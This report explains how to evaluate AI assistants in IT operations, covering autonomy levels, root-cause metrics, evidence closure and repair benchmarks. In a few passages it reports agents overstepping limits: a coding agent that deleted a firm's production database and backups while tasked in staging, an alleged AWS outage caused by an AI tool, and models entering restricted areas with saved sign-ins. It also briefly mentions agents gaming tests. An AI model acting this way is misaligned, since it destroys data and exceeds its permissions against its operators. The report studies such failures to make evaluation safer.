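# Evaluating AI Assistants in IT Operations: Correctness, Hallucination and Time to Safe Resolution

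## The tasks, the assistant and its permissions

IT operations is the work of keeping software services running once people depend on them. It includes watching for failures, repairing them, closing security holes, and changing the servers, networks and settings the services run on. At many companies, site reliability engineers (SREs) do this work and take turns being on call for alerts, including overnight.

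Software has long helped with IT operations. The research firm Gartner introduced the term AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations) in 2016, according to a survey of research on language models in the field by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025). Earlier AIOps tools were mostly machine-learning models that engineers tuned for one task on one system, and their performance often dropped when the system changed. A large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text, needs much less of that tuning. The same model can read logs and manuals, suggest a cause and write the commands for a repair. In this report, an assistant is any system that uses such a model to advise on IT operations or perform them. An agent is an assistant that chooses and runs its own steps.

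How good an assistant is depends on its task and on what it may do without a human's approval, so an evaluator has to specify both before scoring it.

### One incident, from alert to review

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service overnight, and by noon customers wait several seconds for the payment page. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same case, a slowdown after a routine deployment, as its running example.

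The shop finds out because it measures latency, the time between a request and its response. Latency is a common service-level indicator (SLI), a measured property of a service that users notice; error rate is another. A service-level objective (SLO) is the target for an indicator. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example that 99% of calls should complete in under 100 milliseconds. Setting the target as a percentage helps because an average can hide slow requests. In one system that the chapter describes, a typical request took about 50 milliseconds but 5% of requests were 20 times slower. The average stayed flat all day while the slow requests changed a great deal, so an alert on the average would have missed the change. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, advises alerting on what users experience and, as a rule, not on a system's internal behaviour.

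The alert reaches an engineer, who turns to the telemetry, the data that a running system produces about itself. Zhang and colleagues sort it into metrics (numbers such as processor use), logs (records of events, including error messages) and traces (the path of one request through the services that handle it). In the shop, the latency metric starts climbing at 11:40, the logs fill with database timeouts, and a trace shows payment requests waiting on one slow lookup. Root cause analysis means finding the fault or faults behind such symptoms. Here, they could come from the overnight release or from a database kept busy by the rise in traffic towards noon. The release is the obvious suspect, because Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that pushes of new software or configuration trigger a majority of the company's incidents. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer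 at Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at reading logs and traces but reports that they still struggle to tell causation from correlation, as an assistant would have to do here.

The shop had tried to catch a fault like this before it spread by sending the release first to a canary, a small part of the service that receives a change for a limited time while engineers compare it with the rest. In Google's example, if a bad release fails 20% of requests and the canary takes 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. But the shop ran its canary at night, and performance defects typically show only under heavy load.

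At 12:20 the engineer rolls the release back, returning the service to its state before the change, and latency recovers. A rollback is one kind of mitigation, an action that stops the harm to users whether or not anyone has removed the underlying fault. Another common mitigation is a drain, which moves traffic away from a broken replica or region. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, argues for mitigating before anyone fully understands the outage, because the part users can see does most of the damage and diagnosis is very hard to speed up. Engineers still need some understanding of the problem. Mace gives the example of an engineer who drains one instance because of a bad release, only to see the same errors 30 minutes later when the next instance upgrades. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues point out in *AI in SRE* that where many changes go out in quick succession, a rollback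 can also remove security patches that arrived after the bad change.

Engineers call the reach of such side effects the blast radius. Kang (2025), of Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines it as the maximum impact that a failure might have; for an action, it is the set of users, services or data that the action can affect. Rolling back the whole checkout service has a much larger blast radius than changing a canary.

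Whether the incident is over at 12:20 depends on the definition. O'Reilly's *Incident Response*, a chapter of Google's reliability workbook, counts an incident as resolved once responders have mitigated the impact, restored the service to its previous condition, or both. By that definition, the shop's incident is resolved. But suppose that some customers, tired of waiting, pressed the payment button twice and paid twice. The slow lookup is also still in the code and will return with the next release. A stricter definition, under which an incident is resolved once responders have dealt with both the fault and the damage it caused, suits an evaluation of safety better. The shop meets this definition only after it has refunded the duplicate payments and corrected the lookup, perhaps a day later.

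The review comes last. Crume and colleagues describe Google's practice of writing a postmortem straight after an incident is resolved. Its writers record what happened and look for faults in systems and procedures, without blaming any individual. Postmortems, tickets and change records also help an evaluator establish ground truth, the answer or system state against which to score an assistant. These records are imperfect, however. Bilal and colleagues warn that a postmortem may leave out sensitive details and that its writers have the benefit of hindsight.

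### Three jobs

In incident response, the job just described, the assistant produces a diagnosis, a suggested or executed mitigation, and often a summary for the people involved. A wrong diagnosis sends engineers to the wrong component while users wait. A wrong mitigation can make the outage worse. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that draining part of a service may be low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk during a regional traffic peak. Some incidents are break-ins. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) defines the work in these cases as containing and eliminating the intrusion. Service indicators are less useful here because an intruder may not affect latency or error rates. If an assistant wrongly reports that it has removed the intruder, responders may stop work while the intruder still has access.

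In vulnerability remediation, the assistant produces a patch, an upgrade or a change of settings to fix a flaw that an attacker could use. The flaw may not have caused a failure yet. A bad patch can break a feature that customers use. It can also leave the flaw open while the ticket shows it as closed, which is arguably worse than no patch because people stop looking. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists vulnerability analysis among the tasks where a technically correct response may be useless because it comes too late.

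Infrastructure change covers the planned work of creating, resizing, reconfiguring and deleting servers, storage, networks and access rights. The assistant produces a configuration file, a script or a direct call to a cloud provider's programming interface (API). An error can cause losses that no rollback can reverse. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been given a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, which draws on the founder's account, reports that the agent ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it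 unprompted, using an access token that was meant for a limited function but had broad permissions. A single call then deleted a storage volume that held both the data and the backups. The newest remaining restore point was months old, and rental firms could not find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars.

The call was well formed and worked normally, but its target was wrong. Nobody could have seen that from the text of the command alone.

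### Levels of autonomy

An autonomy level states which steps an assistant may take without human approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's five autonomy levels, L0 to L4. Leaving routine monitoring aside, they divide the work as follows.

| Level | Investigate | Approve the action | Carry it out | Handle multi-step resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Human | Human | Human | Human |
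| L1, assisted | Automation | Human | Human | Human |
| L2, partial | Automation | Human | Automation | Human |
| L3, high | Automation | Automation | Automation | Human |
| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

At L3 the permission covers only specific, well-defined scenarios. Multi-step resolution (the last column) means running a sequence of actions, checking their effects and trying another approach when one fails, until the system is stable again. Google treats the step from L2 to L3 as the critical one because, from L3 on, no human approves a change before it happens.

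Google's AI Alert has read-only access and about two minutes to gather context on a new alert and attach it for the engineer. Google's AI Operator investigates alerts and can also act on them. It works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept its suggestion, and at L3 for minor incidents. A separate control program checks each proposed action and changes an L3 request to L2 if the risk looks high at that moment. The same assistant can therefore work at different levels from one action to the next, so an evaluator needs a record of the level at which each action ran.

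The harm from a given error rate depends on the assistant's permission level. Suppose an assistant proposes the wrong action in 5% of 1,000 incidents, which is 50 wrong proposals. At L1, these waste some of the engineers' time and do harm when engineers follow bad advice. At L2, if the approving engineers catch nine in ten, five wrong actions reach the live system. At L3, all 50 reach it except those that automatic checks stop. Expected harm per incident is roughly the error rate, times the share of errors that pass every check, times the average damage from an error that gets through. The numbers in this example are invented, and the nine in ten is probably the least reliable. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that engineers who review large volumes of AI-written code tire and start to rubber-stamp it, and there is no obvious reason why approvals during incidents would be different. They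 also expect a faulty agent to do wider damage than a human operator would, and to do it sooner, because it works so much faster.

Bilal and colleagues define four similar levels, based mainly on the tools an assistant may use: a read-only copilot, an analyst that runs its own queries, a planner with limited power to make changes, and a controller that runs the whole loop. Their search, which ran to 28 August 2026, found 13 operational systems with direct evaluations. One was a copilot, seven were analysts, five were planners and none was a full controller, the level at which errors would do the most harm. No evaluation covered the complete chain of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it and rolling it back.

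### What the measures are, and what they measure

Three measures matter most for these jobs. Operational correctness is whether a diagnosis or action is right for the actual system and within the permitted scope. Hallucination, broadly, is a claim, identifier or action that the available evidence does not support. Time to safe resolution is the time from the start of an incident to a resolution that holds, stays in scope and leaves protected data intact.

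A correct claim can still have no basis, as when an assistant correctly blames the shop's overnight release without opening any logs. Plausible text can also fall short of correctness. Google's evaluators, for example, give no credit for the suggestion to "roll back" unless it names the exact parameters, such as the program and version.

Usefulness and safety come apart too. Google compared incidents with and without an L1 tool that shows the engineer one likely cause, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a 10% fall in mean time to mitigate. That is good evidence that the tool is useful. It says little about how safe the same model would be with permission to act, since an L1 tool changes nothing itself. For agents that do act, *AOI* (2025), which describes a multi-agent system for operations, reports task success, resolution time and a safety score separately. *SRE-Marathon* (2026),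 a benchmark that runs an agent continuously against injected faults, scores progress towards repair and also computes an intervention risk:

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{n_{\text{out}} + n_{\text{forb}}}{n_{\text{exec}} + n_{\text{forb}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{exec}}$ is the number of interventions the agent executed, $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of actions outside the part of the system that the incident affected, and $n_{\text{forb}}$ is the number of forbidden operations it attempted, such as reading protected secrets. Suppose an agent executes 18 interventions, two of them outside the affected part, and attempts two forbidden operations. Its risk is 4/20, or 20%.

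Neither number is enough alone. An agent that never intervenes cannot do damage of this kind, but it also repairs nothing. The risk fraction also gives every bad action the same weight, so an agent with 99 harmless interventions and one attempt to delete the entire test environment scores 1%. *SRE-Marathon* partly makes up for this by separately flagging any run that contains a forbidden attempt and including that flag in its overall score.

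The model is also distinct from the whole system around it, which includes the tools, permissions, automatic checks and people. This distinction is central to a dispute over an outage at AWS. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, reportedly failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, engineers had allegedly let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. The Decoder reports that a senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon rejects this account and blames a misconfigured role, an error that it says could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

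Who is right matters a good deal when scoring the model but hardly matters when scoring the system, because an agent with too much access and an access rule that nobody checked are both part of what the company was running.

Experiments can separate the model's contribution from that of the rest of the system. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilds reported agent incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacks only the suspected cause. In its replication of an incident at a Medicare portal, five models used a browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, but in none of the 30 control sessions. An evaluator who saw only the controls would have passed all five models. Bilal and colleagues accordingly credit an operational result to the whole system unless an experiment has isolated the model's contribution.

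## Scoring a diagnosis

To score a diagnosis, an evaluator needs a trusted answer and a rule for comparing the assistant's answer with it. The choice of rule matters because a diagnosis can pass under one common rule and fail under another. The trusted answer can also be wrong.

### Where the right answer comes from

The surest way to know what caused a failure is to create it deliberately, so evaluators break a test system, for example by pointing a service at the wrong database port, and record what they changed. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) produced 754 cases of 57 fault types this way. They used two demonstration applications: OnlineBoutique, a shop made of 11 services, and TrainTicket, a booking system made of 41.

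An injected fault does not always produce the intended failure. Both applications run on Kubernetes, software that places programs on a group of machines and restarts them when they fail. If an evaluator blocks one machine, Kubernetes may move the program to another, and users notice nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore checked each fault in the running system and threw out the 46 of 800 candidates that showed no stable or diagnosable symptoms. The severity of a fault also varies from run to run, so two agents tested live may face different incidents. To avoid this, the researchers recorded the diagnostic tools' output for each broken system and replayed it to every agent. It is harder to make injected faults realistic. They come from a list that somebody drew up, and they usually occur one at a time.

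Incident records contain unplanned failures. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. Like other postmortems, these reports can omit causes, and the researchers excluded three other companies because most of their reports gave too little detail. Reports written after an incident can also reveal the answer, so the researchers deleted sentences that gave away the cause from the summaries. Models may also have been trained on the public reports. The researchers think memorisation is unlikely to explain much, because the models scored so low, but they cannot rule it out.

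Somebody still has to turn a report into an answer key. In this case two of the researchers labelled each report separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For summaries, causes and mitigations, Tran and colleagues report kappas of 0.89 to 0.91 on the Azure and Google reports but only 0.63 to 0.64 on those from GitHub and Atlassian, which make up 60% of the collection. Even the higher figures measure only how similarly two people read a text, and neither labeller had worked on the systems.

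Incidents with several causes complicate every kind of answer key. At the online shop, removing either the slow lookup or the noon traffic would have kept the payment page fast. A workable rule is to list every fault whose removal would have prevented the harm, and to leave out conditions the system should withstand, such as ordinary noon traffic. The rule needs an exception when two faults would each have caused the harm alone. Removing only one would not have prevented it, so the key should list both. The evaluator should then report both the share of true causes that the assistant found and the share of its named causes that were true, because an assistant scored only on the first could raise its score by naming every possible cause.

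Cloud-OpsBench contains only single faults, so it cannot test how well an assistant diagnoses faults that occur together. ORCA-bench, one of a dozen benchmarks that *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares with its own, includes such faults.

### Four answers to one incident

Suppose the shop's answer key lists the checkout service as the faulty component and a missing index as the fault type. An index lets a database find rows without reading a whole table. The key's written explanation is "payment requests are slow because the new release added an unindexed database lookup". Four assistants investigate, and each gives a one-sentence diagnosis and a ranked list of suspect components. Assistant A ranks the database first and checkout second. The others rank checkout first.

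| Assistant and answer | ROUGE-L | RCA@1 | Reciprocal rank | Component and fault type | Evidence closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "payment requests are slow because the noon traffic overloaded the database" | 0.58 | 0 | 0.5 | Wrong | No |
| B: "the new release made checkout leak memory" | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | Wrong | No |
| C: "checkout now queries orders without an index", from the alert alone | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | Right | No |
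| D: the same sentence as C, after reading the trace and the code | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | Right | Yes |

**Word overlap.** ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, a common form of the score is $2L/(m+n)$. Assistant A shares seven words with the key, which gives 14/24, or 0.58. Assistant C is right but scores low because it shares only the word "an". BLEU, a similar score, counts matching words and phrases of up to four words and has the same weakness.

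In a real incident in July 2022, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads requests over servers. One model gave the cause as "the backend service, API, or database", and Tran and colleagues found that this wrong answer still scored highly. They explain that engineers tend to describe a cause in the form "A due to B", where A is what users saw and B is the fault. The incident summary given to the model already contained A, so the model earned credit for repeating those words even though it got B wrong.

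BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, is of limited help. GPT-4.1 scored between 79.8 and 82.0 out of 100 on the five companies' reports, while Ministral 8B, generally the weakest model, scored between 77.5 and 78.9. The researchers read 125 of GPT-4.1's diagnoses themselves and accepted 34, of which only four matched the recorded cause precisely. Many of the rejected diagnoses contained invented details.

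*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) reports a 140-fold improvement in "correctness" from dividing the work among three prompts instead of asking for everything in one. The score measures only word overlap, counting how many of the nine words in the reference solution, "rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 verify database connection pool", appear in the proposed actions. The single prompt averaged 0.003 and the three prompts 0.417, so the ratio is large mainly because the first number is almost zero.

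The scale also produces wrong scores. The command "rollback auth-service to v2.3.0" is half of the right solution, but it shares four words with that solution and so scores 0.50, which is defined as addressing the symptom and not the cause. "Do not rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0" shares five and would score 0.75. All the trials used one scenario and a very small model, TinyLlama, and no engineer checked the scores. The experiment does support the claim that the three prompts produced more specific text, with version numbers and commands. Drammeh plans to compare the scores with engineers' ratings.

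An **LLM judge** is a language model that reads the diagnosis and the answer key and decides whether they agree. It should reject A and accept C, whatever their wording. Its verdict on B depends on its instructions, because B names the right component but the wrong fault. A judge that sees only the final sentences cannot tell C from D.

It is still largely unclear how far to trust such a judge on root causes. Tran and colleagues decided against using one because models tend to favour their own output, a general model may lack the knowledge to assess a diagnosis, and the score can change with the prompt or from one run to the next. Fu and colleagues did not grade diagnoses because fixed text patterns proved brittle and a rubric would have been subjective. They did use judges to look for agents that gamed the tests, and in some cases the judges agreed poorly with each other. Neither group measured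 how often a judge and an engineer agree about a root cause.

Before using a judge, an evaluator has to measure how well it agrees with engineers, and raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose engineers accept 20 of 100 diagnoses and the judge also accepts 20, but only 12 are the same. They agree on 84 of the 100, but they would agree on 68 by chance, so kappa is 0.5, and eight of the 20 diagnoses the judge accepted are wrong. It also makes sense to use a judge from a different model family than the assistant, and to keep its version and prompt fixed while comparing assistants.

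**Top-k accuracy and mean reciprocal rank.** Bilal and colleagues treat root cause analysis as a ranking problem, in which the agent returns its top $k$ candidates with evidence for each. If $r_i$ is the position of the true cause in the list for incident $i$, and there are $N$ incidents, then

$$\text{RCA@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i \le k], \qquad \text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

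The bracket equals 1 if the true cause is among the first $k$ candidates and 0 otherwise. A cause missing from the list contributes 0 to both measures. If the true cause ranks first in one incident, ranks second in another and is missing from the list in a third, RCA@1 is 1/3, RCA@3 is 2/3 and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5. For an incident with several causes, a common variant of RCA@$k$ counts how many of them appear in the first $k$ places and divides by the smaller of $k$ and the number of causes.

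The choice of $k$ can change the verdict on a method. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) tested BARO, a statistical method without a language model, on 90 faults in OnlineBoutique. BARO ranked the true cause first in 14% of the cases and among the first three in 88%. The gap arose because BARO put the disk activity of the application's database first in 77 of the 90 cases, whatever the fault. An engineer could learn to skip the first line and still find the list useful, but an agent that acted on the first line would usually target the database. So RCA@3 suits an assistant that gives a person a shortlist, and RCA@1 suits one that acts on its own diagnosis.

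**Exact component and fault type.** A ranked list of components doesn't show what is wrong with them. Assistant B gets full marks on RCA@1, although an engineer who believed B would wrongly look for a memory leak. Wang and colleagues therefore require both the component and the fault type to be right. GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of the OnlineBoutique cases but got both right in only 68%. Agents often confused similar faults, such as a wrong image name and a registry that the cluster could not reach.

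Exact matching needs a fixed vocabulary, or it will reject correct answers that are worded differently. Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats partly correct answers. OpenRCA, a widely used benchmark of recorded failures, may ask for the component, the reason and the time of a failure, and gives credit for each correct item. Hu and colleagues found that three methods scored 0.057, 0.051 and 0.038 under this rule on one of OpenRCA's systems. None got any case completely right, so the apparent ranking came entirely from partial credit.

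### Whether the evidence supports the answer

Assistants C and D gave the same correct diagnosis, but C had seen only the alert. To tell such cases apart, Wang and colleagues attach an evidence graph to every case. The graph lists milestones, which are facts that an investigation should establish, and states which combinations are enough. For the shop it might contain four:

- $M_1$: the trace shows payment requests waiting on the lookup.
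- $M_2$: the code of the new release contains a query on a column without an index.
- $M_3$: the database's own report shows that the query reads the whole table.
- $M_4$: the change record shows that the query arrived with the release.

The evidence is complete if the agent has established the first fact and either the second or both the third and fourth, written as $M_1 \wedge [M_2 \vee (M_3 \wedge M_4)]$. A fact counts only if a tool returned it, regardless of which tool the agent used or what it writes about its reasoning. Evidence closure is the share of cases that satisfy the formula. Milestone coverage gives partial credit, so a case in which the agent stopped after $M_1$ and $M_3$ would earn some coverage but would not count toward closure.

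In the benchmark, an agent receives a user's description of the failure and can make up to 20 calls to 12 diagnostic tools, which return information such as logs, settings, alerts and source code. The faults fall into eight categories, from scheduling and start-up problems to defects in the code. The table gives results for three of the eleven models tested. The last column and the accuracy of Qwen3-14B were calculated by subtraction.

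| Model and application | Right diagnosis | Evidence closed | Right, evidence incomplete | Evidence complete, wrong | Right and complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 68% | 39% | 33.1% | 3.9% | 35% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 68% | 40% | 29.4% | 1.5% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OnlineBoutique | 72% | 64% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 56% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | about 43% | 55% | 9.2% | 21.7% | 33% |

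About half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses in OnlineBoutique lacked complete evidence. Qwen3-14B often collected all the evidence it needed but drew the wrong conclusion. GPT-5 was far more accurate, but the two models were almost level on diagnoses that were both correct and fully supported.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash diagnosed 92% of the easy faults in OnlineBoutique and 57% of the hard ones, which were performance problems and code defects. In TrainTicket, it diagnosed 80% of the easy faults and 22% of the hard ones. Slowness there spreads through many services that look healthy, and the injected faults leave no explicit trace. Most of the eleven models are well behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which Fu and colleagues tested on repairs, so current accuracy may be higher.

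Other papers cite this benchmark for a larger gap between accuracy and closure. Fu and colleagues quote an accuracy of 0.76 and a closure rate of 0.38. Both figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on OnlineBoutique and come from an earlier version of the benchmark paper. In the current version, its accuracy is still 0.76 but its closure rate is 0.64, measured on roughly half of the cases. GPT-5's closure rate on the same application rose from 0.21 to 0.39 between the versions, while its accuracy and its average of 5.56 steps stayed the same. The runs are therefore probably the same, and the scoring of the evidence seems to have changed. The gap is smaller than the quoted figures suggest, and a closure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the graphs was used.

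Closure rates could be too low if agents relied on good evidence that the graph omitted. Wang and colleagues checked this by reading 100 investigations that reached the right answer without closure. Only five established the cause by a valid route missing from the graph, and crediting them would have raised the closure rates by less than 0.02. In 73, the agent saw a telling error message and stopped without tracing it back to the faulty setting or resource. In the other 22, the evidence still fitted more than one cause and the agent guessed.

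In one case, an agent saw that connections to port 34001 failed and correctly blamed a wrong database port. But it never looked up the port the database used, 3306, so it could not have written the repair.

Whether a correct diagnosis without complete evidence should count depends on who uses it. An evaluator should count it if an engineer will check it anyway, because a correct lead saves time however the assistant reached it. For an agent that acts without approval, only diagnoses that are both correct and supported should count. A guess based on a familiar error message will fail when another fault produces the same message, and nobody will be there to notice. Even a correct, supported diagnosis can lead to a wrong action. In either case, the evaluator should report correct diagnoses and those that are also supported in separate columns, because a single score would hide the difference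 between GPT-5 and Qwen3-14B.

Closure also depends on the software around the model. In tests that all used the same model (GLM-5.1) and allowed up to 50 tool calls, the coding tool OpenCode and a setup that reviewed its own draft diagnosis each diagnosed 84% of the OnlineBoutique cases correctly, but closure was 81% with OpenCode and 68% with the self-reviewing setup. The coding tool Codex did best, with 86% of cases diagnosed correctly and 83% closure, but used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the basic setup. If an assistant tends to stop too early, changing how it organises its investigation may therefore help without a new model.

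*DataTrace* (2026) notes that OpenRCA 2.0, which adds step-by-step causal paths to the original answer keys, also found that a large share of correct diagnoses were ungrounded.

### Current results and pooled scores

OpenRCA contains 335 failures from a bank, a telecom system and two online markets. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (July 2026) points out that the benchmark supplies neither the time of the fault nor a verified period of healthy operation. This is part of what makes the benchmark hard, because an agent has to work out when the trouble began. The same paper names RCAFlow as the strongest previously published system. In November 2026, *DataTrace* still described even strong models as solving well under half of the cases.

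ITBench-AA, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and IBM Research, has 59 tasks in which an agent must identify the source of a fault from recorded evidence. Frontier models scored below 50%, according to its 2026 launch article, which Fu and colleagues consulted in September. The best models available in December may score higher than those tested for the launch. Neither result is directly comparable with the 76% on Cloud-OpsBench, because the three benchmarks use different faults, data and criteria for a correct answer.

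Within one benchmark, too, the method with the best average across several systems may not be the best for a particular system. Hu and colleagues ran 16 diagnostic methods, none of them based on a language model, on 11 systems from three benchmark families. In seven of the 23 pairs of published methods they compared, the method with the better average did worse on at least one system, though only two of these reversals were statistically clear. In a further test on newer data, CIRCA had the best average of the published methods, at 66%, but on TrainTicket it scored 54%, while another method, SimpleRCA, scored 80%.

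They also found that one member of a pair was less likely to lead the other on every system when its average lead was smaller than the standard deviation, which measures how much the lead varies between systems. Where the average was larger than the standard deviation, 14 of 15 leads held on every system. Where it was smaller, six of eight reversed. Leaderboards usually print only the averages, which aren't enough to make this comparison.

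Small choices in the test software also mattered. One benchmark came with two tables of the same measurements, and BARO's accuracy on one application fell from 85% to 20% when the researchers used the other table. After a library update, another method failed without an error message and returned the components in the order they appeared in the input file. The scoring script graded this list like any other. None of the 23 papers the researchers examined had released enough per-case results for a reader to check for such problems.

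The audit did not cover language models, but its warning sign also applies to them. On Cloud-OpsBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash beats GPT-5 by eight points on OnlineBoutique (76% against 68%) and trails it by five on TrainTicket (63% against 68%). Its average lead across the two systems is 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of about nine. A company whose systems resemble TrainTicket would choose the weaker model for them if it relied on the average.

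## Scoring a repair

After an assistant correctly identifies the new release as the cause of the shop's slow payment page, it still has to choose an action, such as restarting the checkout service, rolling it back or adding the missing index. An evaluator can compare that choice with actions that experts have approved, or carry it out on a test system and measure the result. The comparison takes little effort and works on real past incidents, but only a test run shows whether the action would have worked.

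### Actions that nobody has run

Google makes such a comparison every night on a rolling set of its own recent incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe two scorers that Google uses together. An LLM judge grades the agent's reasoning and tool use against investigations that experts have verified. A conventional program checks whether the proposed mitigation exactly matches the recorded one. Google uses these matches to calculate precision, the share of the agent's proposals that are correct, and recall, the share of the recorded mitigations that the agent proposed.

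Both numbers depend on the records, which Google sorts into three tiers. Experts verify the gold labels. Software generates the silver labels, which Google calibrates against gold and holds to a minimum quality. Bronze labels come from cruder automatic rules. Writing gold labels is tedious, so Google collects them during normal incident work. When an on-call engineer declares an outage mitigated, the incident software suggests which action mitigated it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion.

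Wrong labels open a gap between observed precision, which is how often the agent agrees with the labels, and true precision, which is how often it is right. Let $p$ be the true precision, $a$ the share of correct proposals that the labels mark as wrong, and $b$ the share of wrong proposals that they mark as correct. Then

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-a) + (1-p)b$$

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and the labels mark 2% of its correct proposals as wrong and 60% of its wrong ones as correct, perhaps because the labelling software and the agent both blame the latest release when the cause is unclear. Observed precision is then 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.60, or about 90%, so the agent's apparent error rate is about half its true rate. If experts review a sample by hand, the evaluator can estimate $a$ and $b$ and solve the equation for $p$. Google has experts review a varied sample of incidents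 for this purpose, so that it knows its margin of safety before an agent acts in production, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no precision figures for any agent.

Exact matching can also be too strict. A record shows only what the engineer did, and other actions might have worked too. If the shop's engineer rolled back the release, an agent that proposed adding the index would get no credit.

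Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, deal with this by listing several acceptable plans where an incident has them. Their benchmark, R2Act, contains 302 incidents in OnlineBoutique, the demonstration shop that Cloud-OpsBench also uses. A plan consists of an operation, a target and any further details the operation needs, such as a new memory limit. Every incident comes with a set $A$ of permitted operations and targets, a set $P^+$ of valid plans and a set $P^-$ of invalid ones. A proposed plan $\hat{p}$ passes if

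$$\hat{p} \in P^+ \;\wedge\; \hat{p} \notin P^- \;\wedge\; \hat{p} \in A$$

In one incident, the researchers have broken DNS lookups for the shop's cart service, so it cannot translate the names of other services into network addresses. Repairing the lookup is valid. Restarting the cart service targets the right component but is invalid, because it leaves the broken lookup rule in place.

The best results came from five language models with retrieval, a search step that adds relevant reference material to the prompt. They identified the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid plan in only 36.8% to 60.3%. When a model got both the service and the fault type right, its plan was still invalid in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases. That range applies only to these five models with retrieval, though other papers quote it as if it covered language models in general. Without retrieval,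 the same models proposed invalid plans after 59.1% to 75.3% of their correct diagnoses.

DNS faults account for much of the gap. They make up 96 of the 302 incidents, and none of the five models produced a valid plan for any of them, which accounts for 480 of the 755 invalid plans. On the other faults, the share of valid plans ranged from about 54% to 88%. The zero scores on DNS faults may partly reflect a strict format. Qi and colleagues report that the DNS plans of one model, Qwen, often left out the required dependency, and an engineer might have understood such a plan anyway. But the format cannot explain most of the invalid plans, because 68% of them had the wrong operation.

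The researchers also tried a fixed table that assigns a standard action to each fault type, such as adding replicas when a processor is overloaded. Given the correct diagnosis, the table produced a valid plan in 59.9% of incidents. The best language model did so in 60.5% of the incidents it had diagnosed correctly, so it was hardly better than the table at choosing an action.

Finally, they ran Qwen's plans on a live cluster. All 146 plans judged valid before the test restored the service within 75 seconds, which is good evidence that the valid plans work. But the researchers counted a recovery only if the plan was already on the valid list, so the result does not show how many rejected plans would also have worked.

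### What counts as repaired

On a live test system, the evaluator injects a fault, lets the agent make changes and then inspects the system. Benchmarks differ considerably in what they check. According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab passes a mitigation if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench passes it if the alert has cleared. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) requires that the fault is gone and the system is healthy, based on users' requests as well as the state of the cluster. Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues, adds checks for lasting repairs, scope and damage.

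The table applies the four rules to five possible repairs at the online shop.

| Repair | Services up | Alert cleared | Fault gone, system healthy | Incident-Arena's checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart checkout, so that requests speed up for a few minutes | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Fix the running copy of checkout, but not the stored version that the next restart will load | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
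| Roll back checkout and also give it full control of the database | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Roll back checkout but leave the duplicate payments | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Roll back checkout and refund the duplicate payments | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

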